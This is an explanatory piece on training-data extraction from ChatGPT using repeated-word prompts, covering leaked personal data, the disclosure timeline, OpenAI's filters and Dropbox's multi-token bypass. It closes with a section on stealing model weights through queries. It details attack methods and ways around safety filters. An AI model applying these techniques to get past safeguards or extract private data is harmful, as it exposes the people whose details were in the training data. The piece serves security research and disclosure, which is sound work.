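Every model emitted training text. The share of output tokens that were memorized can mislead, because a model that keeps repeating one product description scores high without revealing anything new. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024), a dissertation by one of the study's authors, gives this as the reason for counting distinct strings. For example, RedPajama's share was nearly twice that of the largest LLaMA model, but RedPajama produced slightly fewer distinct strings.

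Mistral produced 13 times as many distinct strings as the Falcon model of the same size. The corpus may resemble Mistral's training data more closely than Falcon's, which could explain part of the difference. Nasr and colleagues thought the gap was too large to explain this way, and they are probably right, because the corpus contains part of Falcon's training data.

Generating far more output with the same kind of prompts recovered 35% of the discoverable strings in the GPT-Neo sample, so an outsider can extract much of what a model has memorized without having the original text.

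### The chat model looked safe

The researchers then tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, through OpenAI's API. A chat model replies to a snippet of text instead of continuing it, so they explicitly asked the model to write the snippet and then continue it. In one case, the snippet was some of Wikipedia's formatting code. The model copied it correctly, then greeted the user and offered to help.

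They collected 50 million tokens this way. Only 0.02% of them, or about 10,000 tokens, belonged to a memorized string. That is enough for at most 200 passages of 50 tokens. The rate was lower than that of even the smallest OPT model, which had the lowest rate in the earlier tests.

OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct follows instructions but doesn't converse. When the researchers gave it the ordinary Wikipedia prompts, 0.85% of its output tokens were in memorized strings, about 40 times the rate of the chat model. Generating a billion tokens with this model would have cost $2,000, so they generated only about 40 million.

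The gap had two possible explanations. The chat model might have memorized very little, perhaps because it was small. OpenAI had never disclosed its size, but a small model was unlikely to perform so well. Alternatively, it might have memorized about as much as the instruct model, but its training as an assistant kept it from reproducing the text. To find out, the researchers needed a prompt that would make it stop behaving like an assistant.

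### "Repeat this word forever"

The prompt they found was an instruction to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, followed by 50 copies of the word. ChatGPT wrote "poem" several hundred times, then switched to unrelated text. In one run, that text was somebody's email signature, including their contact details.

Nasr and colleagues call this divergence, meaning that the model first performs a repetitive task correctly, then departs from it but continues to write. They came across the effect in July 2023 but did not realize at first that some of the text was training data. Several other people noticed the same behaviour in early August and did not recognize the training data either.

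Most of the text after the divergence is new, and much of it is nonsense. The researchers published a long run that began with the word "book" and turned into reviews of fantasy novels for young readers, author biographies and pages of dates for publicity tours on book blogs. In one nonsensical plot summary, a heroine is torn between "Fowler and a soldier named Fowler". The run also contains the phrase "I mean, it was dark, but", whose ten tokens occur in the corpus too, surely by chance. Chance can't explain another match in the same run, a sentence from a biography of the novelist Holly Black that lists eleven of her books and series in order.

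To turn this into an attack, the researchers sent such prompts many times, discarded the repeated words and looked up the rest in the corpus. *Retracing the Past* (2025) reports that the difference between memorized passages and other divergent text remained poorly understood for some time. It found that the model is usually very uncertain about the next token for a sustained stretch just before it starts to recite memorized text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) links the divergence itself to the special way models process the first token of a text.

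The amount of memorized text the model emitted depended on the word chosen. "Company" made it emit memorized text over 164 times as often as "know" did. "One" also worked well, while "thing" and "to" produced almost nothing. Some words caused divergence less often, and others caused it but led to less memorized text afterwards. Someone who tried only a few ineffective words could easily have concluded that the trick was harmless.

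In these experiments, the attack worked only with single-token words. When asked to repeat a longer word, the model either kept repeating it or replied that the task would not be productive. But Breitenbach and Wood (2024) got memorized text out of OpenAI's models by repeating two-token strings, as they describe in *Bye Bye Bye*, a report on their security research at the file-storage company Dropbox. By then OpenAI was blocking prompts with a single repeated token.

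### What $200 bought

Nasr and colleagues extracted over 10,000 distinct memorized strings for $200 in API fees. ChatGPT emitted training data about 150 times as often as with the ordinary prompts, and three times as often as the instruct model. Since the ordinary rate was 0.02%, roughly 3% of the output tokens were in memorized strings. This figure is a share of the output, though Cooper in one place describes it as nearly 3% of ChatGPT's training data. A share of the training data would be hard to calculate because nobody outside OpenAI knows how large the training set is.

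In the 2025 conference version of the paper, Nasr and colleagues report 27,171 distinct strings for the same $200, although the introduction still has "more than 10,000". Both figures can be true, but the researchers don't explain the change. They add a rule for the tests on open models that a string counts as distinct only if it differs enough from every other string found. Such a rule would lower a count, so it can't account for the higher number.

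Several hundred of the strings were longer than 1,000 characters. The longest, a website's terms of service, had over 4,000. The model emitted 93% of the strings only once and 4% twice, so the total doesn't come from a few passages repeated many times. Some strings do overlap, though. Four of the 100 longest contain the same lines about the silent film actor Harry Carey, each within a slightly different passage.

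The strings came from many kinds of sources:

- **Literature.** Prompts with the words "book" or "poem" produced paragraphs from novels and whole poems, including "The Raven".
- **Research.** The model reproduced the entire abstract of a paper in *Nature* and the bibliographic details of hundreds of other papers.
- **Code.** Much of this was JavaScript that had probably slipped into the training data because nobody had cleaned it out of web pages.
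- **Random identifiers.** These included a bitcoin address and web addresses with long random parts, which a model could hardly produce by guessing.
- **Standard text.** The model recited copyright notices and alphabetical lists of countries. In some outputs it ran two texts together, such as the MIT software licence and another common licence, the GPL.
- **Explicit and violent material.** This included text from dating sites and text about guns and war. It appeared mostly when the word to repeat was itself obscene.

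The technology news site 404 Media traced some of the published examples to CNN, the book review site Goodreads, fan wikis, the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and a casino wholesaler. Most of this text was already on the public web, so the leak did limited damage. But it showed that an outsider could extract ChatGPT's training text without knowing what text to ask for, and the same would apply to any private text OpenAI had included.

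The harm is easiest to see in personal data. The researchers examined 15,000 outputs with a program that recognizes the format of phone numbers, email addresses and postal addresses. They also used a language model to look for less regular cases, such as an email address written out in words, a social media name or a birthday. Then they looked up each suspected item in the corpus, because a model can easily invent a phone number. They found memorized personal data in 16.9% of the outputs. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal data, 85.8% really did.

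These percentages imply around 2,500 outputs with someone's details. The researchers report "dozens" of individuals and don't explain how the two figures relate. The conference version gives a count for phone numbers and email addresses alone, which appeared in 1,455 of 15,309 divergent outputs (9.5%). It cautions that the tools for such counts are not fully reliable.

### Estimating what was left

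An attacker with more money would find more strings. To estimate how many, the researchers first considered a method that ecologists use to count fish. The ecologists might catch 100 fish in a lake, mark and release them, and later catch another 100. If 20 of those have marks, about a fifth of the lake's fish are marked, so the population is around 500. In general, if $N$ fish are marked and $L$ of the $K$ fish in the second catch have marks, the estimate is $NK/L$.

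The method assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch, but a model emits some memorized strings far more often than others. The common strings turn up in both samples, which makes $L$ too large and the estimate much too low.

Good–Turing estimation, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, doesn't need that assumption. It starts from the chance that the next item will be one that nobody has seen yet. In its simplest form, if $n$ is the number of items drawn so far and $n_1$ the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once, then

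$$P(\text{next item is new}) \approx \frac{n_1}{n}$$

Suppose a model has emitted memorized strings 20 times. String A came up seven times, B four times, C three times, D twice, and E, F, G and H once each. Four strings have appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next one is new is about 4 in 20, or 20%. A large number of strings seen only once suggests that many more rare strings haven't come up yet. If the next string is E again, only three strings have appeared once, and the chance falls to 3 in 21, about 14%. If it is a new string, five have appeared once, and the chance rises to 5 in 21, about 24%.

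The researchers simulated the attack continuing for ten million outputs. At each step, the simulation drew the next result at random according to the estimated chances, then updated the counts. They also used a standard correction to stabilize the estimates for rare items.

Of the memorized strings ChatGPT produced, 93% appeared once and 4% twice, so the simple formula gives a chance of more than 80% that the next memorized string would be new. Extrapolating from that rate gives an estimate of at least 1.5 million distinct memorized strings of 50 tokens.

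Nasr and colleagues advise against relying on the 1.5 million estimate. They had tested the method on GPT-Neo, where they could generate enough text to check the forecast. From the first billion tokens, it predicted about 3.6 million distinct strings. After generating 500 times as much text, they had found over 30 million. The forecasts became accurate only once they had about 500 million memorized examples, and for ChatGPT they had less than a thousandth of that. The 1.5 million is therefore a lower bound, and probably well below the true total.

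Their other estimate is bolder. When they plotted distinct strings against all memorized strings extracted, the line for ChatGPT rose more steeply than that of any open model and hardly bent. If it went on to follow roughly the same course as GPT-Neo's, ChatGPT would have memorized hundreds of millions of 50-token strings, amounting to about a gigabyte of text. (Those two numbers only fit together if the strings overlap. A memorized passage of 60 tokens, for instance, contains 11 different strings of 50.)

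The widely repeated gigabyte figure rests on the guess that two models with different sizes and training data behave alike. It extrapolates by a factor of several hundred from the several megabytes of text extracted for $200. The researchers expected the true figure to be higher. At the price of the original experiment, extracting a gigabyte would have cost tens of thousands of dollars, and more as new strings became harder to find.

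### Checking the checker

The other source of undercounting was the limited size of the corpus, which the researchers tested by repeating the search with random subsets. A 200 GB subset would have revealed slightly under 20% of the matches they found with all nine terabytes. From these results, they predicted that doubling the full corpus would add only about 20% more matches, and concluded that their count for the existing outputs was nearly complete.

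A manual check did not support this prediction. The researchers split 494 of ChatGPT's outputs into strings of 50 tokens and searched for each string on Google. They found 150 of the outputs on the web, while the program had matched 70 in the corpus. Part of the difference arose because the researchers accepted near-verbatim copies and the program did not. The prediction also assumed that any text added to the corpus would resemble what was already there, but the web as a whole is more varied.

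The mix of text in a collection affects how many memorized strings it can be used to identify. RefinedWeb revealed fewer than The Pile, although it is more than twice the size. Nearly everything in RedPajama that matched was also in one of the other collections. The researchers suspect that ChatGPT's training data was more like Dolma or The Pile than like RefinedWeb. If so, the matches provide a hint about the make-up of the secret dataset as well as samples of it.

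This method measured leaks, but an attacker would also need to tell which outputs are real training data, ideally without nine terabytes of text to search. For this, the researchers used the best ranking from the GPT-2 study, which compares how well a model predicts a text with how well the zlib program compresses it. They describe the result as high precision, which is generous. Among the 494 hand-checked outputs, about 30% of those the method selected were on the web, and stricter settings didn't improve on this. They also don't explain how they applied the ranking to gpt-3.5-turbo, since it needs the model's own probabilities and they mention elsewhere that gpt-3.5-turbo didn't provide any.

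### What an auditor would have missed

Researchers normally check whether a model has memorized its training data by testing for discoverable memorization, which involves prompting the model with text from that data. Outsiders usually can't do this with ChatGPT because they don't have its training text. After the attack, Nasr and colleagues had thousands of examples of that text.

"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" tested ChatGPT on the 1,000 longest strings the model had emitted, prompting it with all but the last 50 tokens of each. For the terms of service, the prompt contained several hundred tokens of the original, and the model had to supply only the final 50. Since ChatGPT had already written every string in full, a good test of memorization should have caught nearly all of them.

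ChatGPT completed 3.5% of the memorized passages correctly and another 4% with at most five tokens wrong. The usual test therefore failed to detect known memorization in more than 90% of cases.

The researchers then gave the same beginnings to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which had not been used to produce the strings. It completed 75% of the strings exactly and 84% with at most five words wrong.

OpenAI had probably tuned the two models on different data, so the strings they share most likely come from their common pre-training. Training the model to behave as an assistant had left its memorized training data almost intact and only made it hard to extract by ordinary means. The experiment can't separate the effect of the chat template from the effect of the model's learned assistant behavior. An auditor doesn't need to separate them, because the product under test includes both.

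A low score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a chat model is private. ChatGPT appeared to be the most private model in the study when tested with the standard methods, but it turned out to be the least private when prompted with the repeated word. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had tested it for privacy before release, since the company's public descriptions of GPT-4 and the programming assistant Copilot discuss such tests. Those tests could have found almost no memorized training data if OpenAI ran them only on the finished chat model.

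The researchers still recommend testing for discoverable memorization, because it is much easier to measure than what an attacker can extract. The test requires the base model or something close to it. OpenAI could have run it at any time, but outsiders had to substitute the instruct model because OpenAI never released the base model of GPT-3.5.

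## Why the repeated word worked, and how OpenAI responded

Nasr and colleagues could query gpt-3.5-turbo but could not inspect its internals, so they offer speculative explanations of why ChatGPT had memorized so much text and why repeating a word made it output some of that text.

### Many passes over the same text

Nasr and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the model on the same data many times. A company pays for training once but pays to run the model on every query, so for a product as popular as ChatGPT, it can be cheaper overall to train a small model for much longer than usual. For example, a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion weights trained on 2 trillion tokens outperforms a model with 13 billion weights trained on 1 trillion. But good web text is limited, so a developer who wants that many tokens has to train on much of it repeatedly, and each pass gives the model another chance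 to memorize it.

To test the effect, the researchers attacked models that others had trained on parts of C4 for different numbers of passes. They could extract a larger share of the training data from models trained for more passes. Their results on open models fit this pattern. Meta's OPT models, which it trained only briefly for their size, leaked little, while its LLaMA models, which it trained for unusually long, leaked much more.

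This evidence supports the general rule, but OpenAI has never published how many passes it made for gpt-3.5-turbo. Extra passes also can't explain why the chat model needed a repeated word, because the instruct model had memorized the same passages and recited training text in response to ordinary prompts.

### One token is unstable, two are not

The API for gpt-3.5-turbo didn't report probabilities, so the researchers studied repetition in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. They had it repeat 40 different words and recorded how likely it was to write each one once more. For a typical single-token word, this probability fell rapidly from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 repetitions. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% even after several thousand.

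A prompt made up of copies of a single token also caused divergence, often within 200 repetitions, so the instruction to repeat a word "forever" was unnecessary.

The researchers could not explain why one-token and two-token words had different effects. If the model simply tended to abandon monotonous tasks, two-token words should have set off the same behaviour as one-token words. So the cause more likely lies in how a model processes a long run of identical tokens.

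### A false start of a document

During pre-training, developers pack several documents into one training example, with a marker token between them. The text before a marker doesn't help predict the text after it, so the model learns to ignore it. A user who could type the marker might get a chat model to drop the conversation and begin a new web page, as a base model would. OpenAI's API blocks the marker, but Nasr and colleagues suspected that repeating one token many times had a similar effect.

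They tested this on LLaMA 7B, which also diverges. LLaMA has a marker that begins each text. For every token, each layer computes a vector called a query, which helps determine how much weight earlier tokens get. They compared the last layer's queries for the repeated tokens with its query for the marker, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The queries for the repeated tokens quickly became very similar to the marker's, but those for ordinary text did not.

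This is good evidence that repetition can imitate the start of a document, but weaker evidence about what caused the leak, because LLaMA 7B emitted no training data when it diverged.

### What happens inside open models

In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Itay Yona and colleagues, three of them at Google DeepMind, traced the effect through the layers of three LLaMA generations and a Mistral model. Their findings support the document-marker explanation.

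The relevant part of a model is called attention, which lets each token draw on the tokens before it. An attention layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ for every token. The match between one token's query and another's key determines a weight, and the output for token $i$ is a weighted average of the values so far:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \leq i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \leq i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

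Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights $a_{ij}$ for each token add up to one.

Models give a large share of their attention weight to the first token of a text, whatever it is. Researchers call this an attention sink and believe it helps models write fluently by absorbing weight that would otherwise go to irrelevant words. To create a sink, the model has to detect which token comes first. In LLaMA-2, the first attention layer gives more weight to tokens that differ from the one it is processing. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so all its weight goes to itself, which gives it a distinctive output. One or two neurons in an early layer are activated by that output and make the token's vector very large, which draws attention to it in later layers.

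This test fails on a long run of "poem". In the first layer, all the copies have the same value vector, because a token's position affects only its query and key. An average of identical vectors is that same vector, whatever the weights. The five-hundredth "poem" therefore gets almost the same output as a "poem" alone at the start of a text, differing only because of the instruction in front of it. If that instruction has ten tokens and the layer weights all tokens equally, the instruction makes up 17% of the average after 50 copies (10/60) and 2% after 500 (10/510).

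Let $S_n$ be a fixed opening, which includes the user's instruction, followed by $n$ copies of a token, and let $S^*$ be that token alone. Yona and colleagues prove for the whole model that, as $n$ grows, the vector for the last token of $S_n$ converges to the vector for $S^*$. In the limit, the vector contains no trace of the instruction.

The experiments were consistent with the proof. The neurons that enlarge the first token's vector also enlarged the vectors of the repeated tokens, and switching those neurons off shrank both. The number of repetitions required ranged from about 450 for the first LLaMA to 1,000 for LLaMA-2 and 4,000 for Llama 3. Some words, including "dust" and "bit", never produced the effect in LLaMA-2. This may be related to the large differences between words that Nasr and colleagues saw in ChatGPT.

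The mechanism also suggests why two-token words are more stable. When two different tokens alternate, each can attend to the other, so the first layer is less likely to treat either as the start of a text. Yona and colleagues did not test this directly.

They say they have not explained the leak itself. Their example from Pythia, whose training data is public, is a paragraph about 3D printing that paraphrases a web page in the data, so it wouldn't meet the 50-token standard for memorization. Perhaps a model that is no longer following its instructions behaves like a base model at the start of an arbitrary page, and reproduces whatever it has memorized. But LLaMA 7B reproduces training text when prompted with random snippets from Wikipedia, so it is odd that it reproduced none after diverging. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-3.5 had the same neurons.

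### From a glitch to a disclosure

Several people came across the effect in 2023 before anyone understood it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | Dropbox's security team finds that repeated characters can make ChatGPT models ignore instructions |
| 26 May | The press reports a Reddit user's version of the trick |
| 11 July | Milad Nasr notices the effect while working on another paper |
| 31 July | His team finds long passages of the output in The Pile |
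| Early August | Other researchers post similar output online |
| 30 August | The team sends OpenAI a draft of its paper |
| October | Dropbox traces its own finding to repeated tokens |
| 28 November | Nasr and colleagues publish |
| Early December | Reporters find that ChatGPT flags or refuses such requests |
| 24 January 2024 | Dropbox tells OpenAI that variants still work |
| 29 January | Dropbox finds that OpenAI now blocks those variants |
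| 19 March | Dropbox publishes |

The Reddit user had asked ChatGPT to repeat only the letter A as many times as it could. According to BGR's *This bizarre trick broke ChatGPT's computer brain* (2023), the model wrote a series of As and then what looked like a French bulldog breeder's sales page, including a health guarantee for the puppies. The website Futurism tried other letters and got song chords, among other things. A Reddit user suggested that ChatGPT's instructions to avoid repetition caused this behavior, but that wouldn't explain why two-token words didn't trigger it.

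The breeder's page may well have been training data, but BGR doesn't mention anyone checking. In a similar case at Dropbox, repeated tokens made a model write about dog health, and the team took the text for a hallucination, meaning something the model had made up. Nasr and colleagues, however, had a searchable copy of The Pile from earlier work, and when they checked the outputs against it, the long matches were obvious.

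### What OpenAI did

Most of what is known about OpenAI's response comes from people outside the company. Nasr and colleagues thank OpenAI for working with them to reduce the problem but don't describe the changes. When they published, the security news site Dark Reading tried some of their prompts and got no training data. It reported in *Simple Hacking Technique Can Extract ChatGPT Training Data* that it was unclear whether OpenAI had fixed anything, and that the company did not immediately reply to a request for comment. A few failed attempts are weak evidence of a fix, since BGR's reporter had also tried several letters without success in May, three months before the team told OpenAI about the attack.

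404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever' Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* reports that within days ChatGPT had begun to flag requests to repeat a word forever as violations of its terms of service and content policy. When Business Insider asked it to repeat "computer" forever, ChatGPT responded with an apology and a refusal, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Now Refuses To Repeat A Word Forever, Here's Why*. The explanation that circulated, that such prompts are "spammy", came from the chatbot. It is generated text like any other answer and shouldn't count as a statement by OpenAI.

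It's also unclear which rule the requests broke. *ChatGPT Warn Users When Using 'Trick' to Repeat Words Forever* (2023) cites a clause that forbids users to "use any automated or programmatic method to extract data or output from the Services". That describes the researchers' large-scale queries fairly well, but not a person typing one request into a chat window.

OpenAI also put a filter on its API. On 4 January 2024, Breitenbach and Wood saw the filter reject a prompt that contained many copies of a single token. They say this was the first protection against repeated tokens they observed. They date it in one place to the time of the November publication and in another to after it, so it's uncertain whether OpenAI had the filter ready when the attack became public. It's also not known whether the warning, the refusals and the API filter were separate measures.

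### Around the filter in six weeks

The filter looked only for repetitions of a single token. In January 2024, Breitenbach and Wood repeated short combinations of tokens instead and got both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to diverge.

Dropbox's results seem to contradict the earlier finding that longer words never worked, probably because Nasr and colleagues mostly had the model do the repeating, while Dropbox's successful prompts already contained thousands of repetitions. When Breitenbach and Wood asked GPT-4 to repeat a two-token phrase itself, it wrote more than 10,700 tokens without diverging, which agrees with the earlier finding. OpenAI later added a time limit for such long answers, but did not confirm to Dropbox that they were a bug.

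GPT-3.5 produced part of the manual for a command-line program. Four stretches, of 11, 43, 21 and 37 tokens, matched the original almost exactly, but all were too short to count under the 50-token rule. GPT-4 wrote a passage from the Book of Genesis that was close but not identical to a 2016 translation, and the Bible is on many web pages. These outputs alone would be weak evidence, but according to Breitenbach and Wood, OpenAI confirmed that both were vulnerabilities that exposed training data. Outside researchers don't usually get such confirmation.

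Five days after Dropbox's report, OpenAI's filter also blocked the new combinations. OpenAI had asked Dropbox to wait 90 days before publishing but let it publish after 55.

### Patching an exploit

When Nasr and colleagues published the attack, they argued that blocking the repeated word would stop an exploit but leave the vulnerability in place. They took the distinction from software security. If a website inserts whatever visitors type into its database commands, it has a vulnerability, because visitors can type commands of their own. Typing one that deletes a table is an exploit. A firewall that rejects any text containing "drop table" stops this exploit, but other harmful commands still get through. To remove the vulnerability, the programmers must make the site treat visitors' text purely as data.

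The researchers named two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT: it had memorized training text, and it could diverge from its usual chat responses. They predicted that a company could easily train a model to refuse to repeat words, or filter out prompts that asked it to, but that other exploits might look quite different.

The prediction held up when Dropbox got past the filter with only a small variation. In the 2025 conference version of the paper, Nasr and colleagues report that OpenAI had patched their original attack but that the general problem of divergence remained. Every open model they tested diverged, though at very different rates. They also extracted training text from ChatGPT by fine-tuning it. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes how researchers extracted copyrighted books from commercial models in 2025 despite the safeguards.

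Yona and colleagues also developed an exploit for open models, one that a repetition filter would miss. They found that LLaMA-2's first attention layer treats certain groups of tokens alike, so different tokens from one group can activate the same neurons as a repeated word. They did not measure how often this leaks training text, so their findings don't show how much damage an attacker could do with it.

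The comparison with software has limits. A programmer can find and rewrite the faulty line in the website's code, but nobody can find the weights that hold a memorized phone number and correct only those. Memorization also isn't always a flaw, since users may want a model to recite "The Raven" or the MIT licence. Although blocking known exploits doesn't make a model private, it is still worthwhile if the company does it fast, because it protects the people whose details are in a model already on sale.

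### What would count as a fix

A real fix would have to reduce what the model memorizes, keep memorized text from reaching users, or stop the model from diverging. Each approach has drawbacks and offers only partial protection.

**Deduplication** is the easiest measure to justify because it often improves the model too. In Pythia, however, Nasr and colleagues estimate that it reduced the total number of extractable strings by only about 5% in the version with 1.4 billion weights and by almost nothing in the version with 6.9 billion. Both deduplicated versions emitted training text at a slightly higher rate than the standard ones. The researchers blame coarse deduplication methods that left too much repetition.

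Deduplication also doesn't prevent repeated passes over the data. If a developer removes all but one copy of a page and then trains on the cleaned data ten times, the model still processes that page ten times. If OpenAI did make many passes, deduplication would have solved only part of its problem.

**Differential privacy** had protected planted secrets in small models, but it slows training too much to be practical for a large one. Its guarantee also weakens when text is repeated. In its simplest form, it ensures that adding or removing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. For a text that appears in $k$ examples, the limit is $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the limit is 1.6 for a text that appears in one example and 148 for a text that appears in ten. Since models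 mostly memorize repeated text, differential privacy would not be of much use here without good deduplication.

Output filters could compare each answer with the training data and block long matches. A company can check for matches more accurately than outside researchers because it has the actual training data, but it would need a fast index to search it, which could be several times the size of the data. A filter for exact matches would miss copies with a few changed words, and it would block harmless quotations unless the company made exceptions for them. Filtering could also make membership inference easier, because a user could infer from a blocked answer that the text was probably in the training data.

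Editing the model can deal with divergence directly. Yona and colleagues changed LLaMA-2 so that the neuron responsible for attention sinks could no longer react to any token after the first. In their examples, models edited this way kept repeating the word as asked. They describe the effect on five standard tests as negligible. LLaMA-2's scores changed by less than one percentage point, but Mistral lost between 0.5 and 1.1 points on each test, and the first LLaMA lost 1.8 on one. The edit blocks a wider range of exploits than a filter for repeated words, but the memorized text stays in the weights. Yona and colleagues also concede that the edit doesn't fully solve the repeated-token problem.

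Timing probably also influenced OpenAI's choice. Deduplication and differential privacy apply before or during training, so they can protect only future models. A company with 90 days to protect a model that millions of people already use has to rely on filters, refusals and small edits.

GPT-Neo 6B output nearly a gigabyte of training text, and its weights can be compressed to a few gigabytes without making it less useful. From this, Nasr and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the model's capacity goes to text it has memorized word for word. They leave open whether a model would perform better or worse without that text. If it performed better, companies would have a commercial reason to reduce memorization.

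### An argument for outside testing

In March 2025, more than 30 AI researchers proposed a better system for outsiders to report flaws in AI models, in a paper called "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough". The lead author was Shayne Longpre, a PhD candidate at MIT. Will Knight's Wired article on the proposal, *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* (2025), opens with the repeated-word flaw as an example of what outsiders can find. Knight writes that some of the people who discovered the flaw also co-wrote the proposal.

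According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, companies had relied on their own staff and approved contractors to find flaws, who had missed too much. The authors wanted companies to give outsiders permission to probe their models. MIT News quotes Knight's summary of their three main measures: a standard form for reporting flaws, infrastructure at large companies to support researchers who report them, and a system for sharing reports between companies.

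Dropbox got around OpenAI's fix about six weeks after publication, so Knight is too generous in writing that the research team worked with OpenAI to make sure the flaw was fixed before making it public. But the case supports the call for outside testing, because people at Google DeepMind, several universities and Dropbox found the leaks in a model OpenAI had sold for months.

The reporting process worked fairly well here. OpenAI cooperated with both teams and acted on what they told it. The case is a better argument for giving researchers permission to run such tests than for changing how they report the results. OpenAI's terms forbid automated extraction of output, and Nasr and colleagues could not have measured the leak without it. An independent researcher without a large employer might reasonably have been afraid to try.

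The case also shows why companies should share reports of such attacks with each other. Breitenbach and Wood warn that repeated tokens also work on other companies' models and on open models, and a report to OpenAI alone would not have reached those models' developers. Nasr and colleagues avoided this problem by contacting the makers of every model they studied.

Progress since then has been slow. In July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced FLARE-AI in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. This open-source system lets anyone report a flaw in a general-purpose AI system to everyone who needs to know, but at launch it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell AI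 companies about jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards).

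## How output scores reveal the size and weights of a model's last layer

The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT recovered training text but no weights. Research on stealing weights through queries is older than ChatGPT, but for years the exact methods worked only on small, simple networks. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues applied the idea to language models by targeting only the last layer. Their attack needs only elementary linear algebra.

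### Copying a model through its answers

By 2016, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a smaller company, BigML, let customers upload a table of data and train a model on it. Google and BigML also let a model's owner charge others for predictions. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that a buyer could copy such a model for less than the price of a coffee.

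Many of the models were logistic regressions. These multiply each of $d$ input values by a weight, add a constant $\beta$ and turn the sum into a probability:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}$$

The services returned this probability to many decimal places, and an attacker can undo the exponential using $w \cdot x + \beta = \log\frac{f(x)}{1 - f(x)}$. Each query therefore gives one linear equation, and $d + 1$ queries are enough to find all the weights and the constant. For example, in a model with two inputs, if (0, 0) returns 0.881, the formula gives a sum of 2, so the constant is 2. If (1, 0) returns 0.953, the sum is 3 and the first weight is 1. If (0, 1) returns 0.269, the sum is −1 and the second weight is −3.

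Copying the test models took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. On Amazon's service, the researchers needed 1,485 queries and two and a half minutes to make a copy that agreed with the original on every input tested. They attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts. When they used only the predicted category and ignored the probability, they could still copy models almost perfectly, but some attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries.

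Stolen weights can expose training data. In one experiment, researchers copied a face recognition model with 41,216 queries, then used the copy to reconstruct recognizable faces of all 40 people in its training set. Reconstructing the faces directly from the original model would have taken about 20 times as many queries.

For larger models, it is easier to train an imitation on the original's answers. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues did this in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019) with models built on BERT, an early Google language model, and found that even random sequences of words worked as queries. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020), Wallace, Stern and Song imitated the commercial translation services of Google, Bing and Systran. They had each service translate about 4.5 million English sentences into German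 and trained their own models on the results. On BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, Bing scored 32.9 and its imitation 32.4. The other two imitations came equally close, and the researchers estimated that the translations for training one could cost as little as $10.

The imitations resembled the real services closely enough to help an attacker find the services' weak points. The researchers used the imitations to find small changes to the input text that caused serious mistranslations, then tried those changes on the real services. Changing 100°F to 102°F in a plea for help in the heat made one service give the temperature as 22°C.

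In a test on their own models, Wallace and colleagues trained one network to imitate another with a completely different design. The imitation scored 34.2 and the original 34.6, so an attacker can successfully imitate a company's model without even knowing what kind of network it uses.

### Exact recovery of small networks

Attackers who want to imitate a model aim for accuracy, while those who want to match its output on every input aim for fidelity. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) argue that training a copy on the model's answers is a poor way to achieve perfect fidelity, and that an attacker should calculate the weights directly.

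The methods for doing this rely on networks whose neurons are ReLUs (rectified linear units). Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network's output changes at a constant rate as the input changes. When a neuron switches, that rate jumps by an amount that depends on the neuron's weights.

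Suppose a network has two inputs and a single neuron:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3 \cdot \max(0,\ 2x_1 + 4x_2 - 8)$$

While the neuron is off, both slopes are zero. When it switches on, the slope jumps to 6 along $x_1$ and to 12 along $x_2$. An attacker who measures these jumps learns that the second weight is twice the first. The jumps occur where $x_1 + 2x_2 = 4$, which gives the constant. The attacker might then write down $6 \cdot \max(0,\ x_1 + 2x_2 - 4)$. Its weights differ from the original's, but its output is the same for every input, so the attacker can't distinguish the two versions by querying them. In a larger network, reordering the neurons of a layer also leaves the output unchanged. Jagielski and colleagues therefore treat identical outputs as the highest realistic goal, rather than identical weights.

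Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, assumed that the attacker could request the slopes directly, because companies might offer them to explain a model's decisions. They proved that the attacker could then copy a network with one layer of $h$ ReLUs using on the order of $h \log h$ queries. Jagielski and colleagues instead estimated each slope from the outputs for two nearby inputs, so the attacker no longer had to request it. In tests on networks that recognize handwritten digits, they used about 1.2 million queries to copy a network with 100,000 weights, and the copy disagreed with the original on 2 of 10,000 test images.

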